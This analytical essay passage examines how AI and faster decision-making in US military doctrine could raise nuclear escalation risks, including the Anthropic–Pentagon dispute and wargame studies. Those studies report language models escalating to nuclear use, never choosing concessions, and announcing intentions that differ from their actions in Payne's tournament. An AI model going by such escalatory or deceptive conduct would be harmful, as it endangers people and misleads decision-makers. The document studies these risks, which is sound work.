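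In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central log of failures and near misses. The records would be especially useful because they might show whether an approval involved any real checking. The bill would leave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

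Another dispute is over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, barred the model's use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans" in its government contracts, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to put it to any lawful use. In the Pentagon's view, limits on the armed forces should come from the law and the chain of command, and a supplier should have no veto. Anthropic held that a company may set conditions on what it sells. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that procurement law allowed the exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds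 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the White House has told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict AI that US forces depend on.

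### Who decides inside the Army

Faster information also affects the division of authority between headquarters and units in the field. Mission command, which lets subordinates choose their methods, depends on what the U.S. Army calls shared understanding. The main tool for creating it is the common operational picture, a display of the battlefield that several commands build from the same data. A captain who can see the same display as the general has less need to ask for orders, but the general can also use it to watch the captain.

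As early as 2009, P. W. Singer's *Tactical Generals* described senior officers who used live drone video to direct small units from far away. A general who will take the blame for a disaster has a strong reason to intervene, and more accurate data makes interference look more justified.

Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025) that AI agents could take over much of the routine work of planning and let commanders manage with far smaller staffs. A battalion might then do planning that now needs a division's headquarters, and small command posts are harder for an enemy to find. But the same agents would also let a corps headquarters plan in much finer detail for every battalion under it. Whether control becomes more or less centralized therefore depends on how much authority commanders delegate and whether they let subordinates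 use it without interfering.

Optimisation favours central control, even if generals try not to interfere. In the earlier example of matching weapons to targets, the best overall plan assigned the radar to an aircraft, although it was also the launcher's best target. A launcher crew acting on its own initiative would attack the radar and spoil the plan. Headquarters can order the crew to leave the radar alone, which is quick but useless once the situation changes. It can also explain that an aircraft is coming for the radar, so that the crew knows to attack it if the aircraft never arrives. Explaining takes longer, but the crew can still adapt if the radio fails.

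The U.S. Army tells leaders never to surrender the initiative for the sake of synchronisation. It also tells units always to keep a version of the common operational picture on paper maps in case the enemy compromises the digital one. A commander can test fairly easily whether subordinates still know how to act alone by switching off the shared display during an exercise and seeing who waits for orders.

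## Escalation between nuclear-armed states

The Army's doctrine mainly prepares for wars against countries with nuclear weapons. In an appendix to its 2018 pamphlet, TRADOC assumed that neither the United States nor its adversaries would use these weapons. It made this assumption because nuclear use would change the situation so much that US forces would need different methods. It added that commanders must still allow for a nuclear attack in their plans, and that the risk of escalation might limit where and how US forces could operate.

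TRADOC openly set the danger of nuclear war aside, as planners often do with one problem to study another. But this assumption fits badly with its own picture of Russia. TRADOC expected that if US forces gained the upper hand, Russia would rely on the use or threat of nuclear weapons to keep what it had seized. The assumption therefore leaves out the nuclear danger in the scenario where the concept is working.

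TRADOC relies mainly on deterrence to prevent escalation. Forces that are visibly ready to fight, well positioned and authorized to act should persuade an opponent that a quick conquest would fail. If they do, no war starts that could turn nuclear, but this kind of deterrence gives commanders little guidance once fighting has begun.

The 2022 manual pays more attention to nuclear war, often as a possible enemy attack on US troops. The U.S. Army warns that a conventional war may escalate to the use of weapons of mass destruction, which becomes more likely during large-scale combat, particularly against command posts and supply sites. Its remedy is to spread units out. A joint manual of April 2020, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Sees "Increased Potential" for Nuclear Conflict*, similarly tells commanders to plan to continue operations after a nuclear detonation.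 An Atlantic Council article argues that two mistaken views leave the Army less ready for such a war: that training for a nuclear battlefield is provocative, and that nuclear use there is too unlikely to think about.

Avoiding a nuclear attack is a different problem from surviving one, and the manual addresses it in its chapter on crises. The chapter tells leaders to exercise restraint and to design deployments so that an adversary does not mistake them for preparations for a pre-emptive attack. The passage on breaking up an enemy's defences in wartime lists sensors, networks and command posts as targets, but does not warn that some of them may also serve nuclear forces.

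Fighting of this kind could lead towards nuclear use by at least three routes:

- US strikes could hit an opponent's nuclear forces, or seem to threaten them.
- Officers with delegated authority could take a step that political leaders would have stopped.
- Automated warnings and recommendations could leave too little time to notice an error.

Delegated authority and strikes on nuclear forces are dangerous even without AI, although AI could make both worse. The danger from automated warning depends on software, and AI is extending what that software can do.

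### Strikes on systems with two uses

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement". His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) gives the example of US early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war would have a good military reason to blind them, but Washington could not be sure that weakening its defenses against conventional missiles was the only aim.

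Acton describes three ways such an attack could cause escalation. The victim may interpret it as the start of a nuclear strike. The victim may also fear that it is losing the ability to retaliate, and so threaten or use its weapons while it still can. Or it may fear losing the means to limit damage in a later nuclear war, and act while it still has them.

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so US forces hunting for conventional missiles could unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal. Such accidents would be more likely in multi-domain operations than in a campaign confined to the front line, because the Army wants to strike long-range missiles early and cut the links between the enemy's defences.

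Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical sites if the damage would undermine its ability to retaliate. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence against automatic escalation. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed strategic bombers at several bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had no reason to think the attacks were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If the United States carried out similar attacks, Moscow could not so easily rule out that a US nuclear strike would follow.

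A staff working without AI can put the wrong command post on a target list, but software that finds more targets each day would create more chances to make this mistake. The software could also prevent some of these mistakes by flagging sites with a nuclear role and excluding them from its recommendations, but only if intelligence officers had already identified those sites.

### Authority moved downward

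TRADOC asked for authority over operations in cyberspace and the information environment to be granted "earlier, faster, and to lower echelons". The request reflects the problem of stand-off. If an opponent can finish its conquest in days, a unit that waits a week for permission to disrupt a network will get it too late. The request does not concern authority over nuclear weapons.

The drawback of delegation is that fewer people consider the political consequences. An officer who breaks into an enemy network to prepare for a possible war may regard the intrusion as routine. An opponent who discovers it can't easily tell whether it was meant to gather information or disable the network, and will be more alarmed if the network also carries nuclear orders. A political adviser might have seen that risk, but delegation may remove the adviser from the process.

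TRADOC recognised part of this problem, noting that policymakers might keep control of some scarce national capabilities, including cyber and space systems, because of their possible unintended consequences. But one of its listed assumptions was that the US and partner governments would provide the authorities its concept needed, which leaves open what happens if they refuse.

The time needed to prepare cyber operations weakens the case for broad delegation. According to the U.S. Army, many effects in cyberspace take months to prepare, though forces can deliver them quickly once they are ready. Political leaders therefore have time to review an operation in advance and attach conditions to it. An officer could still carry it out after the situation has changed from the one in which they approved it. It would make sense to delegate according to the target, letting local commanders decide whether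 to jam a radar near the front but keeping operations against national command networks under political control.

AI adds pressure to delegate the authority to approve attacks. If software can find a target and plan an attack within a minute, a request for approval that takes an hour looks like an obstacle, even when that hour is the only time anyone spends considering whether to attack.

### Less time to notice a mistake

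In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov needed both the time and the willingness to doubt the warning, and a faster system could reduce either.

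Conventional headquarters face the same problem, because decision dominance depends on speed relative to the enemy. In the earlier example, a US headquarters reacts in 30 minutes and its opponent in 40. If both cut their times by 20 minutes, the United States still leads by 10 minutes, but both sides have less time to think.

Now suppose that a false report of a missile launch reaches the US headquarters and the correction arrives 15 minutes later. At the old speed, the headquarters has not yet acted when the correction arrives, but at the new speed it orders its attack after 10 minutes.

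This is an inference from the Army's premise, and the Army does not draw it itself. Officers could use the time that software saves to check reports, in which case faster calculation would make errors less likely. But each side has a reason not to slow down alone, because doing so would give the other the advantage that both seek.

Slowing the enemy's decisions instead would avoid this race, and it may be the better choice against a country without nuclear weapons. Against Russia or China, it can lead back to entanglement, because an opponent that has lost contact with its forces and can't see what is happening has more reason to fear the worst.

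### Multi-domain precision warfare

China has a similar idea. In its 2022 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon said that in 2021 the People's Liberation Army began discussing a new "core operational concept" called multi-domain precision warfare. The aim is to use networks, large amounts of data and AI to quickly find weak points in the US military system, then attack them with precise strikes from several domains.

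Chinese doctrine closely resembles the US concept of convergence, although this comparison depends heavily on the Pentagon's reading of Chinese military writing. If that reading is right, each side intends to begin a war by attacking the networks the other uses to follow the fighting. This gives both sides a reason to strike early, before they lose their own networks.

The Pentagon also reports that China is preparing a policy of launching some nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. This would make it harder to destroy China's missiles on the ground, which should strengthen deterrence. But it would also make the accuracy of China's warning systems much more important to both countries, and the kind of war that their armies are planning for would strain those systems.

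### What wargames and simulations have found

Researchers use wargames to study how AI might affect a war between great powers, because there has been no such war to observe. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describes a wargame set in a future Asian crisis between China and the United States and its allies, in which both sides had many AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation, and players changed how much autonomy they gave them to signal resolve. The game illustrates how automated forces might react to each other before people can intervene, but it can't show how likely this is because the systems were imaginary.

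*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) later tested five language models in a simulated conflict. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries and chose their actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since its models date from 2023 or earlier.

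*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people, which most such studies do not do. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams facing the same choices. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which is a serious weakness in any tool meant to represent how different leaders might behave.

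Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne added rare accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew that the action was unintended.

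Each model played a leader 14 times, including both sides of one game against itself. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Payne reports.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached strategic nuclear threats or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
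| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 deliberately chose either of the two all-out wars in its row. In the main text, Payne explains that the model chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and that the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Several footnotes, however, describe all-out war as the model's own choice. If the main text is right, Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

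Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference. The deadlines also set when the game would end and did not reduce the time the models had to think. The result is therefore more relevant to how a leader behaves when facing final defeat than to the effects of fast decisions.

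The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained. Even experts might use nuclear weapons more readily in a game, where nobody dies, than in office. The models also played heads of state, which is a different role from that of a staff tool recommending targets. Nobody proposes to let Maven or the Air Force's planning software decide whether to start a nuclear war, so how often a model started one in a game is a poor measure of how such tools would behave.

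The models' forecasts are more relevant, because the Pentagon does want software that predicts what an enemy will do. The models were often accurate in open-ended games, where they could learn from an opponent's past behaviour. They did worse when a deadline changed that behaviour. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's repeated failure to carry out its threats and predicted a conventional mobilisation just before a massive nuclear strike. In another, it raised the possibility that the bluffing might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. An intelligence officer could make the same mistake, but if many headquarters relied on the same model, they could all make it at once.

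### Reasons to expect less danger

Better information can prevent escalation as well as cause it. Petrov could have settled his doubts more easily with a second, independent warning system to consult immediately. Software that compares reports from satellites, radars and other sensors could expose a false alarm sooner and help a commander tell an enemy exercise from preparations for an attack. These benefits depend on keeping the sources independent, since software that combines them carelessly may present one error as if several sensors had confirmed it.

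A credible defence may reduce the risk of nuclear escalation even more by preventing war over Taiwan. Chinese leaders would have less reason to invade if they doubted that they could take the island quickly. Deterrence is the best argument for multi-domain operations, and it does not require the United States to plan attacks on every part of an opponent's command system. Forces that can sink an invasion fleet deny China a quick victory with less risk to its nuclear systems than strikes deep inside the country would pose.

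Political choices may matter more than the technology. In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge uses Cold War evidence to argue that new technology is rarely enough to cause escalation. Governments first choose their aims and strategies, which shape the weapons they develop and how they use them. On this view, the decision to strike missile bases on the Chinese mainland would matter more than whether an algorithm helped to find them. The argument is persuasive about entanglement but less reassuring about false warnings, because leaders may make a sound choice based on bad information.

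The 2022 manual includes a good example of political choice from August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two US officers who were overseeing the trimming of a tree in the Joint Security Area between the two Koreas. Some US advisers wanted a swift and lethal response. Instead, US and South Korean troops returned three days later and cut down the tree, with attack helicopters, artillery, bombers and an aircraft carrier in support. North Korea expressed regret. The U.S. Army presents this as an effective response, and its success did not depend on deciding faster than the enemy.

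### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for deliberate human action in carrying out such a decision.

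Neither government appears to have renounced the Lima statement, but it is a political commitment without the force of a treaty. It does not define human control or provide any way to check compliance. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance anyway, because a government could change the software after they left, and no nuclear power would let a rival examine its command system.

The Lima statement also would not rule out a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning from an AI system, since the president would still have made the decision. The 2022 US policy covers this case better because it extends to the information a president relies on. Directive 3000.09 sets rules for autonomous weapons but does not settle which conventional targets are too close to an opponent's nuclear forces to attack.

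Limits on targets may be easier to check than promises about software. Acton and colleagues at Carnegie proposed in 2021 that the United States, Russia and China agree to keep their spacecraft a minimum distance from one another's high-altitude satellites, including those used for early warning. Each country could monitor the others' compliance from the ground. The agreement would make a surprise attack from a nearby spacecraft harder and give the owner of a threatened satellite more time to find out what was happening, but it would not stop a missile or a cyberattack.
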